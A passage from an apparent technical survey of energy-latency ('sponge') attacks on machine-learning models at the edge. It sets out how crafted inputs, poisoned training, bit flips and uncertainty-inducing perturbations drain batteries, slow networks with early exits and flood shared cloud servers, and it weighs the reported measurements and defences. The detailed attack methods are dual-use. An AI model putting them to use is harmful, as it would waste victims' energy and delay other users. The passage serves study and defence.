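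Which tasks an overrun delays depends on how the operating system divides the processor's time. Under fixed priorities, an overrunning task delays only those with lower priority. This protection is limited because designers often give the highest priority to the tasks that run most frequently, which may not be the most important for safety. The system can also reserve a fixed amount of time for each task, so that only the overrunning one is delayed. Delays can spread between users of a busy cloud server much as they do between tasks on an edge processor.

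### A late brake and a safe stop

A fallback is what the system does when a result is late or missing. It might repeat the last command, use a default value, switch to a simpler model or stop. The choice of fallback can determine whether an attack causes a crash or an interruption.

A delivery robot is moving at 2 metres per second when a person steps into its path. If its vision model is one second late and the robot keeps following its last command, it travels 2 metres before it starts to brake. If it instead brakes whenever it has had no fresh result for 200 milliseconds, it travels 0.4 metres before braking. This fallback is much safer, but it lets anyone who can slow the model stop deliveries, for example with a malicious sign that halts every robot that passes. Stopping may also be dangerous in some places, such as a motorway lane or a railway crossing.

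Crash results therefore apply only to the fallback that was tested. In simulated driving, the attack by Ma and colleagues produced a crash rate of about 95%, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks. Gu and colleagues note that if a system stopped safely, a similar delay would make it unavailable instead of causing a collision. They add that few studies report which fallback the system used.

### Worst-case execution time under attack

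A worst-case execution time is a proven upper bound on how long a computation can take on particular hardware. If an engineer could prove that the example pipeline never takes more than 48 milliseconds, no input could make it miss its 50-millisecond deadline.

Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues report in *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem* that most parts of industry estimate a program's worst-case execution time by running it on a selection of inputs and taking the longest time observed. This generally underestimates the true maximum, so developers often add a safety margin, commonly 20%. Suppose the tracker in the example takes at most 8 milliseconds during months of test drives. With the margin, its budget is 9.6 milliseconds and the whole pipeline's is 46.4, which appears to meet the deadline comfortably.

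A worst-case running time measured on test drives is reliable only if future inputs resemble past ones. A scene that never appeared in months of driving is probably rare on ordinary roads, but an attacker can create it on purpose and show it to the camera in every frame. More test drives would not help much, because they would mostly record more ordinary scenes. Gu and colleagues therefore consider a worst-case figure derived from ordinary inputs unsafe once an attacker can control a component's running time through the content of its input.

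Testing a pipeline with attacks can disprove a claim that it always finishes in 50 milliseconds, but can't prove it. Even if the slowest attack found takes 45 milliseconds, another attacker might find a slower one by searching longer or starting from a different scene. *On Systematic Testing for Execution-Time Analysis* (Bundala and Seshia, 2015) presents a more systematic search, which times a program on a few carefully chosen inputs and calculates which other input should take longest. This search can find the worst input and estimate the worst-case time as accurately as desired. It covers only programs without loops, but a tracker loops over objects and a language model loops over tokens.

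An engineer also cannot always find the slowest run by making every step as slow as possible. Wilhelm and colleagues describe how, on the Motorola ColdFire 5307 processor, fetching an instruction from slow memory could make a program finish sooner. The delay stopped the processor from wrongly guessing which instructions would come next, and undoing that guess would have taken longer than the fetch.

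A model's running time can vary even when its input doesn't affect which operations run. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) timed a neural network whose code contained no input-dependent branches or loops. Over ten runs on an NVIDIA platform, the network took between 16 and 54 milliseconds, averaging 24. The paper concludes that engineers cannot guarantee a worst-case execution time on these graphics chips because they cannot inspect the chips' inner workings.

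A model's running time can be proven to stay under a limit on simpler systems. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) reports a neural controller for a small racing car whose computation is guaranteed to finish within 82.83 milliseconds, against a deadline of 100. The controller runs on Patmos, a processor designed for predictable timing, and uses fixed-point arithmetic, which represents numbers with a set number of decimal or binary places. With the more common floating-point arithmetic, the timing analysis was too inaccurate to guarantee the deadline.

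Such an analysis computes an upper bound from the program and a model of the hardware, so it covers malicious inputs as well as ordinary ones, provided the hardware model is accurate. It also needs a maximum number of repetitions for every loop. For a language model, a limit of 400 output tokens sets that maximum for the loop that generates tokens, but the engineer still needs a proven maximum time for each token, which is hard to obtain on the graphics chips that many edge agents use.

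## Attacks on hardware that skips zeros

On a chip that skips multiplications by zero, an image classifier's energy use and running time can depend on the picture, because some pictures produce more zeros inside the network than others. This can happen even if the classifier runs the same layers for every picture and so has no loop that an attacker could lengthen. An attacker can try to remove the zeros by choosing the picture or by tampering with the model.

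### How a network produces zeros

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a stored weight and adds up the products. In many vision networks, a function known as the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones as they are:

$$\text{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$$

A layer's activations are its outputs, which serve as inputs to the next layer. Activation sparsity is the share of activations that are zero, and density is the share that are nonzero.

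Suppose a layer passes four activations to three neurons. Each neuron has a weight for each activation, so the full calculation takes 12 multiplications. An ordinary picture might produce the sums −0.8, 0.5, −0.2 and −1.1, which ReLU turns into 0, 0.5, 0 and 0. A chip that skips zeros then performs only 3 multiplications. A crafted picture of the same size might produce 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3, which become 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so the chip performs 9. The chip saves work only when an activation is exactly zero, so the number of multiplications triples even though the crafted picture's activations are all smaller than 0.5.

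The density of ordinary inputs also limits the attack. If that density is *d*, the attack can multiply the work by at most 1/*d*, which happens when an input produces no zeros. The limit is 4 in the small layer, but real networks are usually denser. Cinà and colleagues cite measurements in which 44% of a network's operations, on average, involved a zero, which gives a limit of about 1.8. The attack can therefore increase the work by a much smaller factor than one that makes a language model write ten times as many tokens as usual.

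### Which chips skip zeros

A chip can leave its multiplier idle for one step when a value is zero, which saves energy but no time, or skip to the next non-zero value, which saves both. An input with few zeros makes a chip that idles draw more power, and mainly makes a chip that skips run longer. Cinà and colleagues give the example of Cnvlutin, an accelerator design that skipped operations on zero activations. On average, it processed 1.37 times as many images in the same time and halved the energy.

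Gu and colleagues point out that ordinary code for dense calculations on graphics chips (GPUs) does not generally skip scattered zeros. A GPU applies the same instruction to large blocks of numbers at once, and finding the zeros and rearranging the remaining values often takes more work than skipping them saves. A GPU running such code performs all 12 multiplications in the small layer for both pictures, so the attack fails. Special software can change this. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (Müller and Quiring, 2024) mentions a routine that exploits zero activations on ordinary processors, and lists an NPU in Samsung phones among the hardware that exploits them.

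A manufacturer that says a chip "supports sparsity" may mean only that it can exploit zeros among the weights. NVIDIA's A100, for example, speeds up networks in which two of every four weights are zero. The weights are the same for every picture, so an attacker cannot reduce this saving by changing the picture.

The network also has to produce zeros. Many language models use smoother activation functions than ReLU that rarely output exactly zero, so the chip has few zeros to skip.

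### Sponge examples for image models

Shumailov and colleagues' original sponge examples produced thirtyfold increases mostly by making language models handle more tokens, which takes more computation on any hardware. Their attack on image classifiers worked only by leaving fewer zeros for the hardware to skip.

They searched for dense images in two ways. The genetic search, like the black-box searches described earlier, evolves a pool of random images by mixing them and adding noise, favouring those that produce the fewest zeros. The gradient search needs the model's weights to calculate how to change each pixel to make the activations larger.

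Müller and Quiring rebuilt both searches, ran them on seven image classifiers and compared the results with those from nearly uniform images, in which all pixels have almost the same brightness. The table gives the density after ReLU for four of the classifiers.

| Network | Ordinary photographs | Genetic search | Gradient search | Nearly uniform images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 59.2% | 66.8% | 67.2% | 71.0% |
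| ResNet-50 | 51.7% | 59.3% | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| DenseNet-161 | 39.7% | 46.7% | 46.4% | 46.2% |
| MobileNetV2 | 62.1% | 67.2% | 65.1% | 68.4% |

Across all seven, the searches raised the number of non-zero activations by 5% to 18%, and the nearly uniform images raised it by 10% to 20%. Energy use would normally rise by a smaller percentage than the activation count, because the chip also spends energy on work that does not depend on how many activations are zero.

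The searches took between 23 minutes and more than two hours per image, while a nearly uniform image takes almost no time to make. To make one, the attacker draws each pixel from a normal distribution around a single brightness, with a standard deviation of 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. An attacker who wants less conspicuous images can search a collection of photographs for those that produce the most non-zero activations. The top 100 of 50,000 produced 7% to 15% more than average.

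### Why plain images are expensive

It may seem odd that a blank picture takes more work than a detailed one. Müller and Quiring trace this to the steps before ReLU. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, known as kernels, over the image, and each kernel responds to a particular pattern, such as an edge. A flat area contains no pattern, so the responses stay close to zero. Batch normalisation then rescales and shifts them:

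$$\text{bn}(x) = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{v+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here *μ* and *v* are the mean and variance recorded during training, *γ* and *β* are learned values, and *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. When *γ* is positive, a response survives ReLU if it exceeds

$$\theta = \mu - \frac{\beta\sqrt{v+\epsilon}}{\gamma}$$

In common networks such as ResNet, this threshold is more often negative than positive. Suppose it is −0.2. If a flat image produces responses between −0.1 and 0.1, none of them become zero. If a detailed photograph produces responses spread evenly from −3 to 3, nearly half of them become zero.

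Images of pure random noise had a lower density than ordinary photographs on six of the seven networks, so an attacker who fed noise to the camera would usually reduce the hardware's work slightly.

Dense images also transfer between models because the networks share this sequence of steps, so an attacker who cannot query the target can prepare images on a public model. However, Müller and Quiring tested digital images, and a camera pointed at a blank wall would add shadows and sensor noise.

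Even the best of these images left 29% of ResNet-18's activations at zero. Müller and Quiring argue that reducing this share further is hard because the input has less influence on deeper layers, and because an image would have to match every kernel at once, although the kernels respond to different patterns. They do not rule out a better method.

Cameras pointed at the sky or used under water capture fairly uniform pictures even without an attack. Müller and Quiring briefly retrained ResNet-18 on 2,510 such pictures, and its activation sparsity on similar pictures rose by 4.5% on average. Retraining on the same number of random pictures did not increase sparsity.

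### Sponge poisoning

Sponge poisoning gets much closer to the ceiling because it changes the model instead of the picture. The attacker trains a network to classify correctly while producing as few zeros as possible. In the formulation by Cinà and colleagues, training searches for weights *w* that minimise

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D} L(x,y,w)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in P} E(x,w)$$

*D* is the whole training set, and *L* is the classification error on an image *x* with label *y*. *P* is the part of the training data that the attacker controls, and *E* estimates the number of non-zero activations. Because of the minus sign, a higher *E* lowers the objective, and *λ* sets how much accuracy the attacker will give up for more non-zero activations.

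Training works by following slopes, and an exact count has none, because it jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as an activation stops being zero. Cinà and colleagues therefore use a smooth substitute in which each activation *φ* contributes

$$\frac{\phi^2}{\phi^2+s}$$

where *s* is a small constant. With *s* = 0.0001, an activation of 0.1 contributes 0.99 and an activation of zero contributes nothing. A smaller *s* brings the sum closer to the true count but makes training harder.

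Rewarding large activations, as the gradient search for sponge examples does, made the existing activations larger without reducing the number of zeros, and energy use rose by at most 1%. On one network it also cut accuracy from 77% to 19%, a drop any buyer would notice.

Cinà and colleagues estimated energy use with Shumailov and colleagues' chip simulator, which calculates the ratio of the energy a network needs with zero-skipping to the energy it needs without it. For clean networks the ratio was between 0.63 and 0.77, so removing every zero would multiply energy use by about 1.3 to 1.6, depending on the network. The table shows the results when the attacker controlled 15% of the training updates.

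| Training images | Network | Accuracy, clean and poisoned | Increase in simulated energy | Largest possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small everyday objects (CIFAR10) | ResNet18 | 92.3%, 90.9% | 1.23 times | 1.34 times |
| Small everyday objects (CIFAR10) | VGG16 | 88.0%, 87.9% | 1.30 times | 1.45 times |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | ResNet18 | 94.7%, 92.9% | 1.26 times | 1.30 times |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | VGG16 | 93.3%, 93.2% | 1.35 times | 1.41 times |
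| Faces (CelebA) | ResNet18 | 76.2%, 78.1% | 1.46 times | 1.49 times |
| Faces (CelebA) | VGG16 | 77.1%, 79.7% | 1.57 times | 1.59 times |

The attack used up between two-thirds and 95% of the headroom, with the largest losses in the networks that had gained most from zero-skipping. Controlling 5% of the updates worked about as well as controlling 15%. Most of the new activity appeared after ReLU and max-pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each small area), because convolutions rarely output an exact zero even in a clean network.

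In the earlier example of a battery that lasts 50 hours, a 1.57-fold increase in simulated inference energy would cut battery life to about 39 hours if inference takes half of the power, and to about 47 hours if it takes a tenth. The effect on deadlines is also modest. The robot arm in the introduction would still be on time if its model's running time rose by the same factor, because it is late only once the model slows by a factor of 1.7.

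A buyer could set a limit on the model's energy use, but Cinà and colleagues show that an attacker can lower *λ* to stay just below it. The buyer would also struggle to choose a limit, because energy use varies widely among clean networks and nobody knows the right figure before training one.

### The test on two phones

Wang and colleagues, whose phone experiment was mentioned earlier in connection with throttling, tested whether sponge poisoning works outside the simulator. They trained MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3, two small networks designed for phones, on the CIFAR-10 pictures and poisoned 25% of the training data. They used the simulator to find settings that raised energy use without ruining accuracy. Then they installed the models on two phones, one with a Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 chip and one with an older Snapdragon 845. An app classified pictures continuously, starting from a full battery,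 with the phone in flight mode and the screen at its dimmest.

The last column of the table is the logged power multiplied by the running time. It excludes the first ten rounds, which Wang and colleagues recorded separately because the phone had not yet heated up.

| Chip | Network | Battery used, clean | Battery used, poisoned | Change in logged energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 | MobileNetV3, three attack strengths | 16% | 17%, 20%, 21% | −4% to +2% |
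| Snapdragon 845 | MobileNetV3, three attack strengths | 16% | 18%, 19%, 18% | −0.4% to +0.9% |
| Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 | MobileNetV2 | 16% | 20% | −1% |
| Snapdragon 845 | MobileNetV2 | 14% | 16% | +1% |

The mismatch between the battery indicator and the logged energy, mentioned earlier for the strongest attack, also appears with MobileNetV2. Wang and colleagues report that the attack on this network increased consumption by 20% on the newer chip and 14% on the older one. The readings behind these figures rose by four and two percentage points, respectively. Indicator readings across all runs range from 14% to 21%, but that range includes the clean models, so it does not measure the increase caused by the attack.

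Neither measurement is precise. The battery indicator moves in whole percentage points, the power readings come from each phone's own software, and the tables give a single value per setting with no measure of spread. The measurements don't establish that poisoning raised the energy per picture on either phone. Wang and colleagues themselves found no firm effect on the older chip, and they based their conclusion that newer chips are more vulnerable mainly on the battery indicator.

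It is also unclear how many zeros these chips skip. Wang and colleagues cite a Samsung processor, the Exynos 9820, as evidence that phones skip zeros. Its speed rose from 2.1 to 6.9 trillion operations per second when 75% of a network's weights were zero. Sponge poisoning removes zeros from a network's activations, not its weights, so these figures do not show how much time or energy it could waste, even on that processor.

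Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) list this experiment as their only example of an energy-latency attack in *SoK*, a review of attacks on AI in phones. They accept that it increased energy use and latency, though the logs don't seem to fully support this. They also warn that the same poisoned model may not increase either one on a chip that doesn't skip zeros. The same model can therefore affect phones differently, depending on their chips and software.

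### When the cost is in the model

Like other tampering with a model, sponge poisoning lasts as long as the model does, and inspecting the inputs does not reveal it. An accuracy test does not reveal it either. The owner sees only poor battery life, and may have no clean version of the model for comparison.

Huang and colleagues argue that attacking a model is often more practical than attacking its inputs, because a phone's owner normally controls what the model receives, while anyone can extract a model from an app and modify it. The attacker still has to get the altered model onto someone else's phone, for example through a repackaged app. The argument is also weaker for agents, because they read emails and web pages written by strangers.

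Like *SkipSponge*, *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* describes an attack on a finished model. The attack flips a few bits in a device's memory to lower the thresholds at which neurons in a spiking network fire, so they fire more often.

To repair a poisoned model, Cinà and colleagues continued its training with the sign of *λ* reversed, so that training rewarded zeros instead of penalising them. On the face images, this lowered VGG16's energy ratio from 0.98 to 0.56, below the original clean network's 0.63, and reduced accuracy by one percentage point. On traffic signs, the same network's ratio fell only from 0.96 to 0.91, far above the clean version's 0.71, and accuracy dropped by about three points.

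Properly repairing the poisoned network took about as much training as building a new one. After only a few rounds of repair, the network still used more energy than a clean one or was less accurate. Cinà and colleagues conclude that discarding the model takes fewer resources than repairing it, and that an owner who outsourced training for lack of computing power could not carry out the repair. A company that kept a trusted older version could reinstall it, but that version may also be poisoned if the same contractor trained it.

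### Spiking networks

Spiking neural networks rely even more on inactivity. Their neurons exchange brief pulses, called spikes. Incoming spikes charge a neuron, the charge leaks away over time, and the neuron fires only when the charge crosses a threshold. On chips built for these networks, such as Intel's Loihi, a silent neuron uses almost no energy. Each spike triggers one synaptic operation at every connection it reaches, so a neuron with 100 outgoing connections that fires three times causes 300 operations. Ordinary inputs are very sparse, which can leave an attacker more room to add activity than in a ReLU network where half the activations are already nonzero.

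An earlier attack, *SpikeAttack*, multiplied the number of spikes by about 1.7 to 2.5 on photographs converted into spikes. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* tests inputs that already consist of separate events. Two of its three networks take input from an event camera, which reports changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking full pictures. The third recognises spoken digits from the output of a simulated inner ear.

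The stronger attack calculates a new set of changes for each recording. It pushes every neuron to fire at every time step, rewards spikes that support the original answer and keeps the number of altered events small. The weaker attack applies the same mask to every recording. At each position it covers, the mask removes an existing event or adds one if the position is empty. Building the mask takes about a minute and requires ten sample recordings per class.

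| Task | Synaptic operations, crafted for each input | Answers unchanged | Synaptic operations, fixed mask | Answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.50 times | 99.5% | 1.19 times | 91% |
| Spoken digits | 1.61 times | 99.9% | 1.24 times | 73% |
| Hand gestures | 2.60 times | 98.5% | 1.09 times | 89% |

The stronger attack is hard to notice because, on the gestures, it altered only 0.11% of the input positions and the network reached its answer after almost the same number of time steps as before. But calculating the changes for a 1.45-second gesture took about four minutes on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, so an attacker could not keep up with a live camera.

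The mask needs no calculation during the attack, but it is easier to notice because it changes more answers. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on gestures, 8 on handwritten digits and about 10 on spoken digits. An attacker could apply the mask through a compromised sensor driver. The paper also suggests using a fixed light in the camera's view or a steady sound near the microphone, but the masks were tested only in software. A light would probably be a poor substitute for the gesture mask, which must line up with the recording to the millisecond and must also remove events.

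A fixed pattern seems harder to find for conventional networks. The same paper notes that *Phantom Sponges*, an attack on object detectors, began as a search for a single pattern that would increase the work inside the detector's network. That search failed, so the attack targets a later processing step instead.

The energy figures for spiking networks are estimates. The paper multiplies the number of synaptic operations by 23.6 picojoules, the published figure for the first Loihi chip, and leaves measurements on a real chip to future work. The estimate excludes the energy for updating each neuron's charge and the constant power the chip draws regardless of input. Including the constant power would make the percentage increase smaller. By this estimate, the mask would make a device that classifies one gesture per second use about 70 extra joules a day, or roughly 7 watt-hours a year. That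 could matter for a sensor meant to run for years on one battery, but would matter little for a device charged weekly.

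## Attacks on models that stop early or hand work to the cloud

Skipping zeros saves energy only on certain chips. A network that stops once its confidence is high enough also saves work on ordinary hardware, because it doesn't run its remaining layers. An attacker can remove this saving by keeping the network's confidence low. Some devices send low-confidence pictures to a larger model in the cloud. On these devices, the same attack adds communication delay and can slow the service for other users.

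### How early exits save work

An image classifier ends with a layer that gives each possible class a probability. A network with early exits also has classifiers partway through, which compute these probabilities from the outputs of middle layers. At each exit, the network compares its confidence, usually the highest probability, with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.9 and the first exit labels a picture "cat" with probability 0.95, the network stops and returns that label. If the highest probability is only 0.6, the network continues to the next exit. The last exit gives an answer whatever its confidence.

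A lower threshold saves more work but lets through more mistakes, so developers tune it on pictures that they did not use for training. Suppose a network with three exits ends up with these figures:

| Exit | Time to reach an answer | Share of ordinary pictures | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 ms | 60% | 6 ms |
| Second | 25 ms | 30% | 7.5 ms |
| Last | 50 ms | 10% | 5 ms |

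The average running time per picture is 18.5 milliseconds, or 37% of the full 50 milliseconds. If an attack stops every picture from exiting early, each one takes the full 50 milliseconds, which is 2.7 times the average. A picture that normally leaves at the first exit takes five times as long, while one that normally reaches the last exit takes as long as before.

The extra classifiers also take time. If the two early ones need 1 millisecond each, the same network without them would take 48 milliseconds, so under attack the device is slightly slower than it would be without early exits. Gu and colleagues also warn in their survey that an attacked adaptive model can use more resources than the fixed model it replaced.

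The attack cannot make the network take longer than 50 milliseconds, a limit the developer knows in advance. It therefore causes missed deadlines only if the developer allowed less time than that, for example by relying on the average.

### Keeping the network unsure

Attacks designed to cause wrong answers don't reliably slow a network with early exits, because the network can be confident in a wrong answer. Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, tested several such attacks. They scored each network's use of its exits from 0 (it never stops early) to 1 (it stops almost at once on nearly every picture). One network based on VGG-16 scored 0.77 on ordinary pictures. An attack that caused errors at all its exits cut accuracy from 89% to 10% but raised the score to 0.85, which means the network tended to stop earlier under attack.

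Their own attack, DeepSloth, instead makes every exit as undecided as possible. It searches for a small change *δ* to the picture *x* that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K-1} L\big(F_i(x+\delta),\,u\big) \quad\text{with}\quad |\delta_j| \le \epsilon \text{ for every pixel value } j$$

*K* is the number of exits, *Fᵢ* gives the probabilities at exit *i*, and *u* gives every class the same probability. *L* measures how much *Fᵢ* and *u* differ, and *ε* keeps the change faint. The search takes 30 small steps, each in the direction that lowers the sum. Finding that direction requires the network's weights.

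DeepSloth lowered the VGG-16 network's score from 0.77 to 0.01, but it also cut accuracy to 13%, which an owner would notice. A version that slightly favoured the correct class kept accuracy at 81% with a score of 0.02. An attacker can therefore remove almost all the benefit of stopping early and still leave most answers correct.

The attack is much weaker when it uses one fixed pattern for all pictures. On the same network, such a pattern lowered the score only to 0.62 and accuracy to 65%. It barely affected MSDNet, a network designed around early exits, lowering its score from 0.89 to 0.85. An attacker without the victim's weights can prepare pictures on a substitute network. Pictures prepared on a VGG-16 network trained for a different set of 100 classes lowered the victim's score to 0.63.

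Some language models with early exits stop when several consecutive exits agree, instead of when one exit is confident. *Energy-Latency Attacks* describes SAME, an adaptation of DeepSloth designed to also keep consecutive exits from agreeing.

### One delay, two very different factors

Hong and colleagues also considered a network that a developer splits at its first exit. The edge device runs the part up to that exit and returns an answer if the confidence there is high enough. Otherwise it sends the input to the rest of the network in the cloud. They estimated that the round trip to a nearby Amazon data centre takes about 11 milliseconds. They attacked MSDNet on two image datasets.

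| Pictures | Sent to the cloud, ordinary | Sent to the cloud, attacked | Average delay, ordinary | Average delay, attacked | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 5% | 96% | 0.5 ms | About 11 ms | About 20 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 67% | 99.97% | 7.4 ms | About 11 ms | 1.5 |

The delays match the share of pictures sent to the cloud multiplied by 11 milliseconds. Both attacks end at practically the same delay, but their slowdown factors differ more than tenfold because the device handled nearly all the CIFAR-10 pictures itself before the attack. The larger factor mainly reflects how well the early exit had been working.

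A slower connection would increase the added delay but leave both factors unchanged. With a 100-millisecond round trip, the attack would add an average of about 91 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image and 33 per Tiny ImageNet image. The delays appear to leave out the device's own computing time, and including it would shrink both factors.

The paper's abstract reports a 1.5- to 5-fold increase in latency. That range doesn't match the factors in the table, and the body of the paper relates it to the attacker's effort. Each picture took about 2 milliseconds to prepare on a data-centre graphics chip and delayed the victim by roughly 4 to 10 milliseconds.

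Even without an attack, every picture that goes to the cloud takes the full 11 milliseconds. DeepSloth makes this delay common but doesn't lengthen it, so only devices that can't tolerate the delay on every picture could miss deadlines because of the attack.

### Networks that skip layers or drop parts of the picture

Other networks adjust their depth by skipping layers, or their width by switching off parts of a layer. *ILFO* (2020) was an early attack on such networks. *Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer by Exploiting Input-adaptive Optimization* (Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) reports that ILFO was unstable against networks with adjustable width, and that a later attack, *GradAuto*, corrected this by balancing its effect on the different switches. Attacks can also transfer between designs. When Hong and colleagues gave pictures prepared against MSDNet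 to SkipNet, which skips layers and has no early exits, SkipNet's saving fell from about 50% of the computation to 32%, so it did roughly 1.4 times as much work.

A vision transformer cuts a picture into small squares and processes each as a token. Some versions drop tokens that seem uninformative, such as patches of plain sky. Yehezkel, Zolfi and colleagues (2024), in *DeSparsify*, attacked three of these methods:

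- A-ViT adds to a running score for each token at every layer and drops the token once the score reaches a threshold, so the attack keeps the scores low.
- ATS samples tokens according to their importance. The attack makes all tokens look equally important, so that the sample includes as many different ones as possible.
- AdaViT uses small decision networks to choose what to keep, and the attack pushes them towards keeping everything.

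The table shows the work per picture in billions of arithmetic operations. Without any token dropping, the network needs 4.6 billion.

| Method | Ordinary pictures | Attacked pictures | Increase | Share of the saving lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ViT | 3.57 | 4.60 | 1.29 times | 100% |
| ATS | 3.09 | 4.20 | 1.36 times | 74% |
| AdaViT | 2.25 | 3.27 | 1.45 times | 44% |

The methods rank in opposite orders in the last two columns. AdaViT kept more than half of its saving, but its workload grew the most because it had saved the most to begin with. For ATS, operations increased by 36%, although the paper's introduction presents the 74% figure as that increase.

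*SlowFormer*, an earlier attack on the same three methods, uses a single square patch, for example 64 by 64 pixels, that works on any picture. According to Goyal and colleagues, it increased computation by 1.2 to 1.4 times but cut accuracy by more than 76 percentage points. The attacker can add a loss term that preserves accuracy. *SlowFormer* counted operations and did not measure power.

Yehezkel and colleagues measured energy on a desktop RTX 3090 graphics card. On a network using ATS, an energy-saving method, the attack raised the energy per picture from 2.7 to 4.6 joules, a factor of 1.72, but raised the time only from 12.8 to 13.8 milliseconds, a factor of 1.08. The card's average power must therefore have risen by a factor of about 1.6. Such an increase drains a battery faster even if the device already computes without pause. The same network without ATS used 3.0 joules and took 10.9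 milliseconds per picture, so the attacked network with ATS used about 50% more energy than the network without it.

For A-ViT and AdaViT, the attack hardly changed the card's energy use. The versions that Yehezkel and colleagues tested set dropped tokens to zero but still processed them, so the attack had almost no real saving to remove on this card. Neither *SlowFormer* nor *DeSparsify* used edge hardware, and the attack added almost no running time with ATS, which is a reason not to convert operation counts into milliseconds on a phone or drone.

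### When uncertain pictures share one cloud server

In confidence-based offloading, a device runs a small model and passes uncertain inputs to a separate, larger model in the cloud. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) attacked a published system of this kind. Its small classifier took 1.30 milliseconds per picture on a Jetson Orin Nano Super, and its large one took 27.4 milliseconds on an A100 data-centre chip.

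The device compares the probabilities of its two most likely classes and sends the picture to the cloud if the gap is below 0.72. If it assigns 0.90 to "fox" and 0.05 to "dog", the gap is 0.85 and the device classifies the picture itself. If altering the picture changes these probabilities to 0.80 and 0.15, the answer is still "fox", but the gap is now 0.65 and the picture goes to the cloud.

On 1,000 test pictures, faint alterations raised the share sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%, so the same number of pictures caused 2.16 times as much cloud work. Attackers with less access did worse but still succeeded often:

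| Attacker | Sent to the cloud, ordinary | Sent to the cloud, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the device's model | 46.3% | 99.9% |
| Sees only whether each picture goes to the cloud, up to 31 tries | 46.3% | 88.5% |
| Prepares pictures on a different model | 46.3% | 69.4% |
| Adds one fixed pattern to every picture | 45.9% | 78.8% |

An attacker who can choose the picture doesn't need to alter it. Nearly half of ordinary pictures already go to the cloud, so a random set of eight has a 99% chance of including at least one that does. The alterations matter when the attacker has to use a particular picture. They were digital, and the experiments did not test whether they still work when photographed by a camera.

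The attack also reduced accuracy, although its objective did not require this. On the 999 pictures that reached the cloud under attack, the large model was right 90.6% of the time with the clean versions and 82.4% with the altered ones.

### Why other users wait so much longer

A modest increase in cloud work can cause a much larger increase in waiting time. Gu and colleagues simulated 50 users who each submit one picture per second to a system with a single cloud server, which can process about 36.5 pictures per second. Ordinarily 46% of the pictures, or 23 per second, reach the server and keep it busy 63% of the time. If half the users are attackers, all 25 of their pictures per second go to the cloud, along with about 11.5 from the other users, which brings the server to full capacity.

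A standard formula for a simple queue gives the average wait before processing as

$$W = \frac{\rho}{\mu(1-\rho)}$$

where *μ* is the number of requests the server can process per second and *ρ* is the share of that capacity in use. With *μ* = 36.5, the average wait is about 47 milliseconds at 63% of capacity, 364 milliseconds at 93%, and 2.7 seconds at 99%. Requests arrive unevenly, and a nearly full server has little spare time to clear the backlog after each burst.

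The formula assumes an unlimited queue, but the simulated server held at most 64 requests and rejected the rest. A full queue takes about 64 × 27.4 milliseconds, or 1.75 seconds, to clear. The 99th-percentile delay for legitimate users' cloud requests (the time within which 99% of them finish) came close to this limit, rising from 166 to 1,737 milliseconds, a factor of about 10.5.

The attack multiplied the delay by between 2.26 and 12.8, depending on when requests arrived. The delay under attack was always between 1.6 and 1.8 seconds, so most of the variation came from the delay without an attack. That ordinary delay was 757 milliseconds when all users sent their pictures at the same moment, because the server already had bursts to work through, and 133 milliseconds when they sent them at regular but unsynchronised times.

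Spare capacity protects the other users much better than any of these timing patterns. With 30 pictures per second instead of 50, the attack multiplied the delay by only 1.6. The simulation used measured processing times but excluded network delay, and its single server processed one picture at a time. A cloud provider that processes pictures in batches or adds servers when demand rises could avoid much of the delay, though it would pay for the extra computing.

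### Does forced offloading drain the battery?

Offloading can save a device's battery when the alternative is to run a large model locally. In both of these systems, however, the device finishes its own share of the computing before it decides whether to send the picture, so a forced offload saves no local computation and uses extra energy for the radio and for waiting.

If the local model uses energy *e* per picture, each offload adds *s*, and the device sends a share *q* of its pictures, the average energy per picture is *e* + *qs*. An attack that raises the share from *q* to *q′* multiplies this energy by

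$$A = \frac{e+q's}{e+qs}$$

If the local model uses 10 millijoules and each offload adds 50, raising the offload rate from 46.3% to 99.9% multiplies the energy by 1.8. If each offload adds only 1 millijoule, the factor is 1.05. The increase depends almost entirely on the radio, the signal strength and how long the device stays awake for the reply. A long queue in the cloud could also drain other users' batteries if their devices stay awake while they wait.

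Nobody has established these values for the attacks described here. Hong and colleagues do not report device energy. *GateDrain* lists energy among its hardware measurements and radio energy among its estimates, but gives no figure for either. Its Jetson measurements show how fast the small model runs, but not how the attack affects the device. Forced offloading could plausibly drain the battery, but these experiments did not demonstrate that it does.

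### Defences and their cost to legitimate users

One defence trains the network on pictures altered by an attack. Hong and colleagues found that this raised the VGG-16 network's score under DeepSloth from 0.01 to between 0.32 and 0.44. However, its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 89% to about 72%, a large loss for a device that may never be attacked.

Another defence coarsens or compresses each image before the network processes it, to try to remove faint alterations. *DefQ* (2023) does this for networks with early exits by rounding the input to fewer values. Rounding also hinders the attacker's search, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged and so doesn't show which direction to try next. *DefQ* conjectures that defences of this type would also withstand attackers who adapt to them.

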